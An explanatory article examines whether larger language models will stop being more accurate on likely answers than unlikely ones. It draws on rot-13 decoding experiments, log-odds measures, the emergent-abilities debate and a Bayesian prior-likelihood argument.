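# Should larger language models stop depending on how probable the correct answer is?

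## How the likelihood of the correct answer affects a language model's accuracy

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use these models to translate, write programs, do arithmetic and solve puzzles, and many of these tasks have exactly one right answer. Language models give that answer more often when it is a likely piece of text than when it is an unlikely one, even on tasks where likelihood has no bearing on correctness. Researchers documented this effect in models from 2023 and 2024. Whether it should disappear as models get larger is an open question, and the arguments on both sides start from how these models learn.

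### Next-token training

Developers build a language model mainly by next-token training. They feed the network passages of text, mostly from the internet, and at every position the network estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After *she poured herself a cup of*, a good model puts most of the probability on words like *tea* and *coffee* and almost none on *gravel*. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable in the same context. Developers don't need to teach arithmetic or translation separately, because internet text contains sums followed by their answers and sentences followed by their translations. A network that gets better at predicting the text tends to get better at those tasks too.

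A model trained this way also assigns a probability to any whole string. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each judged in the light of the tokens before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If a string has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. For a full sentence the product is tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead (the natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6). A total closer to zero means a more likely string. Extra tokens almost always lower the total, so a fair comparison of likely and unlikely sentences needs sentences of about the same length.

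Output probability is how likely the correct answer is to appear in text, judged without the question. It differs from the probability of the answer given the question. For example, 29 has a lower output probability than 30 because it appears in text less often. But after a list of 29 letters and a request to count them, a perfect predictor would put nearly all of its probability on 29.

### Rot-13, a task where probability should not matter

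In a deterministic task, each input has exactly one correct answer. One example is encoding text in rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, so that *Stay here!* becomes *Fgnl urer!*. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the cipher twice restores the original. People use rot-13 on internet forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so a fair amount of it ends up in training text.

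Decoding replaces one letter at a time, so F becomes S, g becomes t, and so on. It doesn't matter whether the result makes sense. A short program would decode any message equally well, whether the result is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" or "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

### Measuring the effect

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested whether language models behave like that program. They predicted that the models would not, because they reasoned from Bayes' rule that a model with any uncertainty about the answer will favour candidates that are already likely as text. To test this, they built three sets of 100 sentences, designed to differ in output probability and as little else as possible.

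The high-probability sentences came from recent articles on Global Voices, an online news service. The researchers used GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, to rank the sentences by their most surprising token. They kept the 100 least surprising sentences that had no grammatical errors, unusual names or violent or sexual content. To make the medium-probability set, they had RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanked-out words, replace tokens in these sentences with others that were improbable in context but had the same number of letters. They then picked grammatical versions by hand. The bridge sentence above became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" To make the low-probability set, they shuffled all but the first and last words of each medium-probability sentence.

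The scores also came from GPT-2. The average log probability was −58.4 for the high set, −86.3 for the medium set and −144.5 for the low set, with just under 20 tokens a sentence in all three. If these are natural logarithms, the typical token probability was about 1 in 19, 1 in 80 and 1 in 1,500. GPT-2's scores only approximate the probabilities that the tested models would assign, but the differences are so wide that the order of the sets is hardly in doubt. The coded messages had nearly equal log probabilities across the sets (−302.6, −304.5 and −306.9), because English in rot-13 looks like gibberish regardless of the original sentence.

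Each prompt explained the cipher, gave *Stay here!* as a worked example and then presented the message. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly, ignoring stray quotation marks. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The model always produces the token to which it assigns the highest probability, so random sampling cannot account for the errors.

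The 2023 preprint covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, published in PNAS in October 2024, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the results don't describe current systems.

### The results for GPT-4

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. With 100 sentences in each set, that difference is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. McCoy and colleagues also found higher accuracy on high-probability answers in other deterministic tasks, though the size of the gap varied widely. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on six of these tasks. The accuracy gap is accuracy on high-probability answers minus accuracy on low-probability ones. The counting figures come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) by Ku,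 Campbell and colleagues, a later paper that McCoy co-wrote.

| Task | High-probability answer | Low-probability answer | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% | 38 |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% | 44 |
| Decode Pig Latin (*frogs* → *ogsfray*) | 83% | 28% | 55 |
| Swap each *a*, *an* or *the* with the word before it | 83% | 2% | 81 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% | 9 |
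| Count the letters in a list | 97% (answer 30) | 17% (answer 29) | 80 |

In the sentence tasks, a single error makes the whole answer wrong, which magnifies differences in accuracy. Suppose a decoded sentence has 20 tokens, each right or wrong independently. Then getting 51% of whole sentences right corresponds to getting about 97% of tokens right, and 13% corresponds to about 90%, so the model was decoding most of the cipher correctly even on word salad.

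Word salad is also a rather extreme kind of unlikely text, and a sceptic could wonder whether broken grammar is doing all the work. Another of the group's experiments speaks to this. McCoy and colleagues took the high-probability sentences and changed one word in each to a similarly spelled word that was still grammatical but out of place. In one case people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded the word as *changed*. The coded word was *punagrq*, and *changed* would have required *punatrq*. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, since the hypothesis predicts which wrong answer should appear, and that answer did appear. (The researchers suspect that people would often make the same slip.)

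The researchers tested 30 lists of every length from 1 to 100, so 97% and 17% would correspond to 29 and 5 correct answers. Size can't explain the difference in accuracy between lengths 29 and 30. As a broader check, they took twelve numbers, such as 20, 45 and 100, that occur in a large web corpus at least twice as often as each of their four nearest neighbours. Accuracy was much higher for these numbers than for the neighbours, although the average size was the same. But models miscount in more than one way, so a wrong count alone is weak evidence of a pull towards common numbers. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen 2.5-32B did badly on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words, tending to answer 12 for the 11-word lists and 14 for the 15-word lists. Gemma 9B instead defaulted to a single mid-range number for longer lists.

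McCoy and colleagues found that output probability had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of the five models on all five text tasks in the table, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on the cipher in every condition, so no effect could appear. For Claude 3 on acronyms, the effect did not reach significance.

### Output probability, input probability and task frequency

The probability of the input, meaning the text given to the model, can also affect accuracy. When GPT-4 was given English sentences to encode into rot-13, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones. On most tasks, the researchers found little or no such effect. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where GPT-4 scored 99% for the most frequently mentioned people and 23% for the least. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model depends on having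 seen that name in training. When the answer can be worked out by a rule, rare inputs often do no harm. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that a word's frequency made no difference to how well models counted its letters.

Task frequency is how often examples of a task appear in the training text. Decoding rot-12, a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, is no harder than decoding rot-13, but rot-13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% for every other shift. Every shift was tested on the same high-probability sentences, so output probability cannot explain the difference. Claude 3 also did well on some of the rare shifts, which McCoy and colleagues took as a sign of "a more generalizable decoding strategy", but its accuracy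 was still highest at 13.

The effects of input and output probability are harder to separate in some tasks than in others. They are easy to separate in the cipher task because the coded inputs are all about equally unlikely. For acronyms, the researchers drew all the input words from the same common vocabulary and varied only the word that the initials spelled. In article swapping, moving an *a* or a *the* by one place leaves most of the sentence unchanged, so an unlikely output comes with an unlikely input. The two probabilities were so closely correlated that a regression could not separate their effects.

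To address this, McCoy and colleagues ran four versions of the swap task on high-probability sentences. In two versions, GPT-4 turned sentences with scrambled articles into good English, and it scored 83% and 62%. In the other two, it turned good English into scrambled text, and it scored 57% and 5%. The versions with grammatical inputs therefore had the lowest scores, when they should have had the highest if the input were what mattered. They concluded that output probability was mainly responsible but that something else also contributed, since one kind of scrambling was harder than the other in both directions. That seems right, but it makes the 81-point gap in the table a poor estimate of the effect of output probability alone.

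They also tested rot-13 in both directions. Rot-13 is its own inverse, so encoding and decoding are the same operation on letters, yet GPT-4 scored 51% when the English sentence was the output and 21% when it was the input. Length might explain the whole difference if errors accumulate by token. The coded text takes about 46 tokens and the English about 20, and under the independence assumption used above, a per-token accuracy that gives 51% over 20 tokens gives about 21% over 46. Length would not explain the difference if errors accumulate by letter, because the two texts have the same number of letters. Reversing the order of words is also its own inverse, but both directions take about 20 tokens. GPT-4 still did better when the output was the normal sentence, scoring 97% compared with 86% in the other direction.

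### Two expectations about scale

Scale here means the parameters, training data and compute used in next-token training. One view is that increasing scale raises accuracy overall, but accuracy still depends on how probable the correct answer is. McCoy and colleagues lean toward this view because GPT-4 was more accurate than the smaller GPT-3.5 but showed the same pattern. The opposite view is that with enough training, a model learns a general algorithm, a procedure that computes every answer in the same way, so the answer's probability no longer affects accuracy.

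## What it would mean for scale to erase the effect

A prediction that larger models will stop depending on output probability could mean any of three things:

- Zero gap on a test: a model gets likely and unlikely answers right equally often on some particular set of questions.
- Vanishing gap: the accuracy gap on a test gets ever closer to zero as scale grows, though it may never quite reach it.
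- Zero slope: output probability has no influence on the chance of a correct response, so a harder test wouldn't reveal a gap either.

The probability slope is the change in the log-odds of a correct response for each one-unit increase in log output probability. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so 50% accuracy is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6. They are better than accuracy for comparing a weak model with a strong one because they have no maximum or minimum, while accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%.

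### How a gap can close while the slope stays the same

In an invented example, a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly are a + z, where a is the model's skill at the task and z is the effect of output probability. The value of z is +1.5 when the correct answer is likely text and −1.5 when it is unlikely. The model's accuracy is then 1 / (1 + e^−(a + z)). Suppose larger models have a higher a and the same z.

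| a | Accuracy on likely answers | Accuracy on unlikely answers | Accuracy gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 64 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.85% | 97.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 99.98% | 0.02 | 3 |

Output probability matters equally in all four models, but the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers varies. The gap is small at the bottom because the model fails at nearly everything (a floor effect) and small at the top because it succeeds at nearly everything (a ceiling effect). Even at a = 5, the model fails on unlikely answers about 20 times as often as on likely ones. Someone who tested only the models at −5 and 0 would wrongly conclude that scale makes the effect far worse, while someone who tested only those at 0 and 5 would wrongly conclude that scale nearly removes it.

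So a vanishing gap doesn't imply a zero slope. But if the slope is zero, likely and unlikely answers have the same log-odds and therefore the same accuracy on every test, provided the questions differ in nothing else. If the slope only shrinks towards zero, the gap does too, because the gap can never exceed a quarter of the difference in log-odds. A zero gap on one test implies neither a zero slope nor a vanishing gap. Gemini 1.0 had no gap on the rot-13 cipher because it never decoded a message, and a better version could easily have had a gap.

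The gap and the slope can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a larger model raises *a* from −5 to 0 and cuts the slope for output probability to a third, so that *z* shrinks from ±1.5 to ±0.5. The accuracy gap would grow from 3 percentage points to 24.

The choice of measure also affects how real results compare. GPT-4's accuracy gap between likely and unlikely sentences was larger for decoding Pig Latin (83% against 28%) than for reversing words (97% against 53%). In log-odds, reversal has the larger gap, about 3.4 against 2.5 for Pig Latin. With 100 sentences per set, neither ordering is certain, but the size of the accuracy gap is not a reliable measure of the effect's strength. For rot-13, the log-odds differ by about 1.9. The likely and unlikely sentences differ by about 86 in log probability, so the log-odds of a correct answer rise by roughly 0.02 per unit of log probability.

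### Floors and ceilings in real tests

At a = −5, a test with 100 questions of each kind would produce about three correct answers in one set and none in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%. McCoy and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared encoding in rot-13 and the much rarer rot-12. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference, which they attributed to its near-zero scores on both ciphers.

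Very high scores can hide an effect of output probability, just as they hid effects of task frequency in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. Since most of the scores were very high, they made two of the tests harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with *i*, so that the first letter was no help. o1 then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, which is rarer in text. For ciphers, they varied the output probability. o1 decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the answers were likely sentences, but it did worse on rot-12 when they were less likely. The number of tokens o1 used before answering also revealed some differences in difficulty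 that its accuracy did not show.

McCoy and colleagues claim that unlikely answers are harder for language models than likely ones. They argue that finding this difference in some settings supports the claim, even if models score near 100% on both kinds of answer in others. That is fair, but it also means that high scores can't refute the claim. A refutation would need to show that accuracy doesn't change with the probability of the answer on tests where the model still makes plenty of errors.

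### How length magnifies small differences

Because a single error spoils a whole answer, small differences in accuracy per letter grow with the length of the message. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a model decodes each letter correctly 99% of the time in unlikely messages and 99.9% of the time in likely ones, with independent errors. It would then decode a whole 50-letter message correctly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) if the message is unlikely and about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰) if it is likely. The gap of 0.9 points per letter becomes about 35 points per message. It would be 4 points for messages of 5 letters and 60 points for messages of 500. The same model can therefore appear to depend very little or very heavily on output probability, depending on how long the messages are.

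Real errors aren't this independent. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of decryption problems, includes short texts averaging about 70 characters and long ones averaging about 182. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was 32% accurate on the short texts and 21% accurate on the long ones. If every character carried the same independent risk of error, its accuracy on the long texts would have been only about 5%. Five other models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, also lost less accuracy than independence would predict. A plausible reason is that a model either finds the right method for a message or doesn't, and the wrong method fails on short and long messages alike. So the independence calculation is a decent guide to whether length raises or lowers accuracy, but it can badly overstate by how much.

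Length also distorts the slope if researchers calculate it from whole answers. For example, a smaller model might get 90% of letters right in unlikely messages and 98.9% in likely ones, while a larger model gets 99% and 99.9%. In both models, the log-odds of getting a letter right are 2.3 higher in likely messages than in unlikely ones. But for whole messages of 50 letters, if errors are independent, the difference is 5.6 in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger one. A researcher who scored whole messages would think that scale had more than halved the slope, even though the effect on each letter hadn't changed. Measuring the log-odds one token at a time avoids this problem.

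### The dispute over sudden gains with scale

There is already a long-running argument about how much of this kind of thing explains the apparent jumps in what larger models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models perform near chance up to some threshold of scale and then do much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces the jumps. They supposed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly. If a correct answer needs L correct tokens and errors are independent, then

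Accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

When L is large, this stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, although nothing changes suddenly at the level of individual tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

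Their argument is about overall accuracy, but it also applies to the accuracy gap. If accuracy per token improves smoothly for both likely and unlikely answers, but later for unlikely ones, the exact-match gap can open abruptly and then close abruptly. So if the gap suddenly disappeared at some model size, that alone wouldn't be good evidence that the model had acquired a general algorithm.

The formula describes a model that samples its tokens, but McCoy and colleagues used something close to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, and a correct token with a probability of 0.28 could rank first or third. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct token ranks first in 24 models from four families. The rate improved smoothly with size, following a power law, and requiring many correct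 tokens in a row again made the improvement steep. They didn't separate likely tokens from unlikely ones, so their result doesn't show whether the two improve at the same pace. Greedy decoding also allows the gap to be exactly zero even when the slope isn't. If the correct token is far more probable than any other on every question, making the answer less likely shrinks its lead but doesn't change the output.

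Later work suggests that the metric doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same body of text. On MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, models scored at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice, a continuous metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the way Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. Under their formula, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump.

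The reply most relevant to output probability concerns random variation between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points, and then tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, although a series with only one model per size could appear to jump.

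A procedure for adding numbers of any length is fairly similar to a general algorithm for decoding any message. If large language models behave similarly, one model could have such an algorithm while another of the same size, trained on the same data, lacks it. A comparison with one model per size could then show the effect persisting or disappearing by chance. Whether large models do behave this way is very uncertain, since most of the evidence comes from tiny models trained on a single task. Zhao and colleagues did find the same split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, when they reset part of the network 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version didn't split on the same mixture, so chance may matter less in larger models.

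*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claimed jump is more credible if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and if a mechanism inside the model explains it. It seems reasonable to apply the same tests to a claim that the probability effect has disappeared.

### Comparisons between models of different sizes

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost all of McCoy and colleagues' tasks but showed the same pattern. They concluded that scaling "may not fully overcome" the influence of probability, and the comparison supports little more than that. GPT-4 still had a clear gap in accuracy on tests that were supposed to vary little besides output probability, so the effect had not disappeared. But the gap could be shrinking with scale and could still vanish in some larger model.

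It would be hard to establish a trend from these two models even with more tests. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of parameters, the training data or the compute for either one, so outsiders can't tell how much larger GPT-4 is or what else changed. If GPT-4's training text contained more rot-13, for instance, its accuracy might have improved without any increase in size. Both models were also trained further to follow instructions. McCoy and colleagues left this training out of their analysis, and it may have differed between the two. Even if the slope were lower in GPT-4, two models would be too few to show whether it would fall to zero with scale or level off well above it.

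Smaller open models might have helped, because researchers can learn far more about how they were built. McCoy and colleagues ran preliminary tests on two, OLMo and Llama 2, but both scored 0% on most tasks, which was too low to reveal a trend.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the effect of output probability on a deterministic task across several sizes of one model family, with scores high enough to interpret. The closest is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025). Musawi and Lu tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on shift ciphers, using English words and random nonsense words. Their exact-match accuracy was zero in nearly every condition. Musawi and Lu also reported the character error rate, which captures partial success by measuring how much of the output is wrong at the level of single characters. The table gives this rate for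 their simplest prompt, and lower is better.

| Model | Shift 3, English | Shift 3, nonsense | Shift 6, English | Shift 6, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 79% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 78% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56% | 48% | 56% | 60% |

The larger model in each family made fewer errors on both kinds of text, but the difference between English and nonsense followed no consistent pattern. Llama 3.1 70B did better on English at a shift of 3 and better on nonsense at a shift of 6, while Qwen2.5 32B did the reverse. The scores also combine decoding with encoding, where the correct answer is gibberish whether the input is English or nonsense, so half of the test hardly varies output probability.

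The choice of metric matters here too. At a shift of 3, Qwen2.5 32B got 14% of the English texts exactly right and 4% of the nonsense texts, but its character error rate was worse on English. Perhaps when it fails to decode an English text, it writes other English words, with most of the letters wrong. But the difference in exact matches is only about seven texts against two, so it may be due to chance. GPT-4o was the only model with scores well above the floor. It decoded all the English texts at a shift of 3 and 28% of the nonsense ones, but Musawi and Lu didn't test a smaller version of it.

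Research on a different bias gives some reason not to assume that size helps. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models assign higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones, and found that associations between words often mislead them. In several open families, smaller models did better than larger ones. For example, BLOOM models with up to 1.7 billion parameters outperformed those with 3 and 7 billion. The task isn't deterministic, so the result may not carry over to ciphers or counting.

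The same researchers used a design that would work well for studying output probability. To examine the effects of parameters and training data directly, they used Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, with saved copies from different points in training. Having many sizes is important. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how models interpret words for probability, found lower error in the larger of two Gemma 4 models but cautioned that a few models per family can't separate an effect of scale from incidental variation. Pythia's largest model has only 12 billion parameters, so the whole family would probably score near zero on rot-13. Researchers would need an easier task, such as reversing three or four words, and would have to make it harder as the models improved.

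## The argument from Bayes' rule that the effect persists

McCoy and colleagues based their prediction on the task of predicting text and not on any particular model, so their reasoning could apply equally to much larger ones. It has four premises:

1. A language model's task is to find the output that maximises P(output | input), the probability of the output given the input.
2. By Bayes' rule, the same output maximises P(input | output) × P(output).
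3. A model's estimates of P(input | output) are imperfect, so several outputs stay possible even when only one is correct.
4. P(output) then helps to determine which of them the model produces.

P(output) is the prior, the probability of a candidate answer before the model takes the input into account. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate answer accounts for the input. The conclusion is that models will do better when the correct answer has a high prior.

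Premise 1 simplifies how models work. Greedy decoding goes one token at a time, so it doesn't always produce the most probable whole answer. But Bayes' rule applies to single tokens too, with the prior now being the probability of the next token given the answer so far, so little depends on the simplification. Premise 2 is ordinary mathematics. Bayes' rule states that

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

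and since P(input) is the same for every candidate, dropping it doesn't change which candidate comes first.

Premises 3 and 4 are the most open to dispute. With perfect likelihoods for rot-13, the coded message would have a likelihood of 1 under the correct sentence and 0 under every other sentence. Multiplying by the prior would leave every wrong sentence at zero, however probable it was to begin with. Output probability can therefore affect the answers to a deterministic task only through errors in the likelihood. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that a model's estimates are "unlikely to be perfect" in practice.

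### The prior as an added term

Let c be the correct answer to an input x, and let r be its strongest rival. Dividing Bayes' rule for c by Bayes' rule for r removes P(x). Taking natural logarithms then gives

ln [P(c | x) / P(r | x)] = ln [P(x | c) / P(x | r)] + ln [P(c) / P(r)]

The left side is the log-odds of the correct answer over its rival. The first term on the right is the evidence from the input, and the second is the contribution of the prior, which is negative when the rival is more probable text. If these are the only two candidates, greedy decoding produces the correct answer whenever the sum is positive.

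The input's probability, P(x), cancels, which fits the finding that unlikely inputs often don't reduce accuracy. Task frequency affects the likelihood. Models see few examples of rot-12 in training, so their likelihoods for it should be noisier, which gives the prior more influence on the answer. This fits o1's results, in which rot-12 was harder than rot-13 only when the answers were less likely text.

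In the formula, better likelihoods increase the evidence term, but the prior's coefficient stays at 1. So if larger models follow the formula, the accuracy gap on any fixed test should shrink towards zero while the probability slope stays the same, as in the invented example above.

GPT-4's rot-13 scores imply a slope of about 0.02, far below 1. Part of the reason may be that the formula compares the correct answer with its strongest rival, while the experiments measured only the probability of the correct answer, which is a rough stand-in for that comparison. The closest rivals to a word-salad sentence are also word salad, since changing one word of "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" hardly makes it more natural. The output probability can therefore fall by 86 units while the prior term changes by only a few. Scoring whole sentences also distorts the slope, and GPT-4 may not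 combine evidence and prior the way the formula does.

### A one-letter example

GPT-4's confusion of *chanted* with *changed* makes a convenient test case, because the words differ by one letter. The coded word was *punagrq*, in which the *g* stands for *t*. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model gets each letter of the cipher wrong at a rate e and spreads its errors evenly over the 25 wrong letters. If the word is *chanted*, the coded *g* has a likelihood of 1 − e. If the word is *changed*, there should have been a *t* in that place, and the *g* has a likelihood of only e/25. The other six letters fit both words equally well, so they cancel. The likelihood ratio in favour of *chanted* is

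(1 − e) / (e/25) = 25(1 − e)/e

Suppose that *changed* is 1,000 times more likely than *chanted* in context. The correct word is the more probable answer only if 25(1 − e)/e exceeds 1,000, so e must be below about 2.4%. If *changed* were 100,000 times more likely, e would have to be below about 0.025%.

| Error rate per letter (e) | Largest prior ratio the correct word can overcome |
|---|---|
| 10% | 225 |
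| 1% | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | about 25,000 |
| 0.01% | about 250,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the correct word overcome a prior ratio roughly ten times larger. As a model's likelihoods improve, its failures therefore shift to less probable answers. A model whose error rate fell from 10% to 0.1% would start getting *chanted* right but would still fail on some even less probable word.

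But the effect persists at every scale only if e never reaches zero, and none of the four premises establishes that. Premise 3 was clearly true of the models that McCoy and colleagues tested. Extending it to all larger models is a further premise that needs its own support. The training text may be one source of permanent error. People who post decoded messages sometimes make mistakes or tidy up the wording, so even a perfect predictor of that text would put a little probability on *changed*.

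Assuming that errors are spread evenly is generous here. Rot-13 turns *t* into *g* and *g* into *t*, so a model that decoded the other six letters but copied the *g* would also write *changed*. If half of all errors were copies of this kind, the likelihood ratio would be 2(1 − e)/e, and e would have to be below 0.2% to overcome a prior ratio of 1,000. The thresholds depend heavily on which mistakes a model makes, and nobody has measured that for GPT-4.

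### What the wrong answers look like

Copying can't explain the other substitutions that McCoy and colleagues reported. Each altered word was within two single-letter edits of the original, and GPT-4 turned *owl* back into *own*, *otters* into *others* and *beige* into *big*. A slightly unreliable likelihood would produce errors like these, because the rivals most likely to win are those spelled similarly to the correct answer. In the illustration, at an error rate of 10%, a rival that differs from the correct answer in one letter would need a prior 225 times higher than the correct answer's. A rival that differs in two letters would need one about 50,000 times higher, because the likelihood ratio applies twice.

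As the likelihood becomes less informative, the answer should depend less on the message. When e reaches 25/26, or about 96%, the model is guessing letters at random. The likelihood ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the prior alone decides the answer. GPT-4 came close to this on rot-10. Its answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the correct ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and many were famous sayings. It decoded a message about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question" and more of the speech from *Hamlet*, and another message as a saying about excellence often attributed to Aristotle. McCoy and colleagues attribute such answers to nearly uniform likelihoods, which meant the model was in effect sampling from its prior.

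The prior can't be the only influence, because greedy decoding from the prior alone would give the same answer to every message. Spaces and punctuation survive a shift cipher unchanged, and they seem to have influenced the output. On rot-12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the correct lengths, and the comma is in the right place. This fits the Bayesian account fairly well, since the likelihood still carried information about word lengths and punctuation, and the prior supplied the rest.

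Other errors are harder to explain this way. On rot-2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". *Decryption* is much rarer than *decision*, so a bias toward likely text can't explain the switch. McCoy and colleagues think words about ciphers carried over from the instructions into the answer.

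The Bayesian account can accommodate this if the prior is the probability of the answer given the instructions but not the coded message. Bayes' rule permits that definition, and *decryption* is presumably much more common after a paragraph about ciphers than in text generally. But if the prior can vary with the wording of the prompt, it becomes harder to predict which answers will have a high prior, and easier to explain almost any error afterwards.

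### Small probabilities on wrong answers

McCoy and colleagues expect uncertainty to be common because neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The final calculation in a standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so in that literal sense premise 3 will hold at every scale.

Under greedy decoding, though, a small probability on a wrong answer makes no difference. In the earlier illustration, with an error rate of 0.1% and a prior ratio of 1,000 against *chanted*, the correct word is still ahead by about 25 to 1, so greedy decoding always produces it. Sampling between the two words would produce *changed* about 4% of the time, compared with about 0.004% if the words were equally likely in context.

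This objection refutes the simple version of the argument, in which any non-zero likelihood for a wrong answer is enough for the effect to persist. It doesn't account for the experimental results, because under greedy decoding the wrong answers must have been more probable than the correct ones. The argument still supports a narrower prediction, that under greedy decoding the effect will remain on tests where some correct answers have a prior disadvantage larger than the model's evidence for them.

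Premise 4 also does not follow from premise 3, since a model can be imperfect without depending on output probability. For example, a model could decode each letter in isolation, always putting 98% of its probability on the right letter and spreading 2% over the others. It would favour *chanted* over *changed* by 1,225 to 1 in any sentence. Its sampled answers would sometimes be wrong, but no more often for unlikely words than for likely ones.

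Bayes' rule still holds for this model. The likelihood ratio implicit in the model's answer is 1,225,000 to 1 if the prior favours *changed* by 1,000 to 1, and 1,225 to 1 if the prior is even. The errors in its likelihoods exactly offset the prior. So premise 4 requires likelihood errors that don't cancel the prior, and Bayes' rule alone can't guarantee that.

Training somewhat favors combining the coded letters with the context, because using both usually improves a network's predictions of text. The substitutions of *own* for *owl* and *others* for *otters* suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 combined the two. Experiments would be needed to show whether a much larger model would do the same.

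### Whether networks contain anything like a prior

Another objection is that nobody has found a network that stores a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them together. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models do this. Their analysis is at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system has to solve and leaves open how the system solves it. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because departures from the ideal show which behaviour needs another explanation.

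That is a reasonable defence of the argument as an account of GPT-4, but it is less useful for predicting how larger models will behave. A rough approximation might become closer or looser as models grow, and analysis at the computational level doesn't show which. Evidence about the procedures inside networks could help.

The last step of the network, the output layer, turns its internal state into a probability for each word. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied a bias in this layer, a fixed set of numbers that the network adds to the words' scores regardless of the text. The bias raises the scores of common words and lowers those of rare ones. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, it acts much like the added prior term in the log-odds formula.

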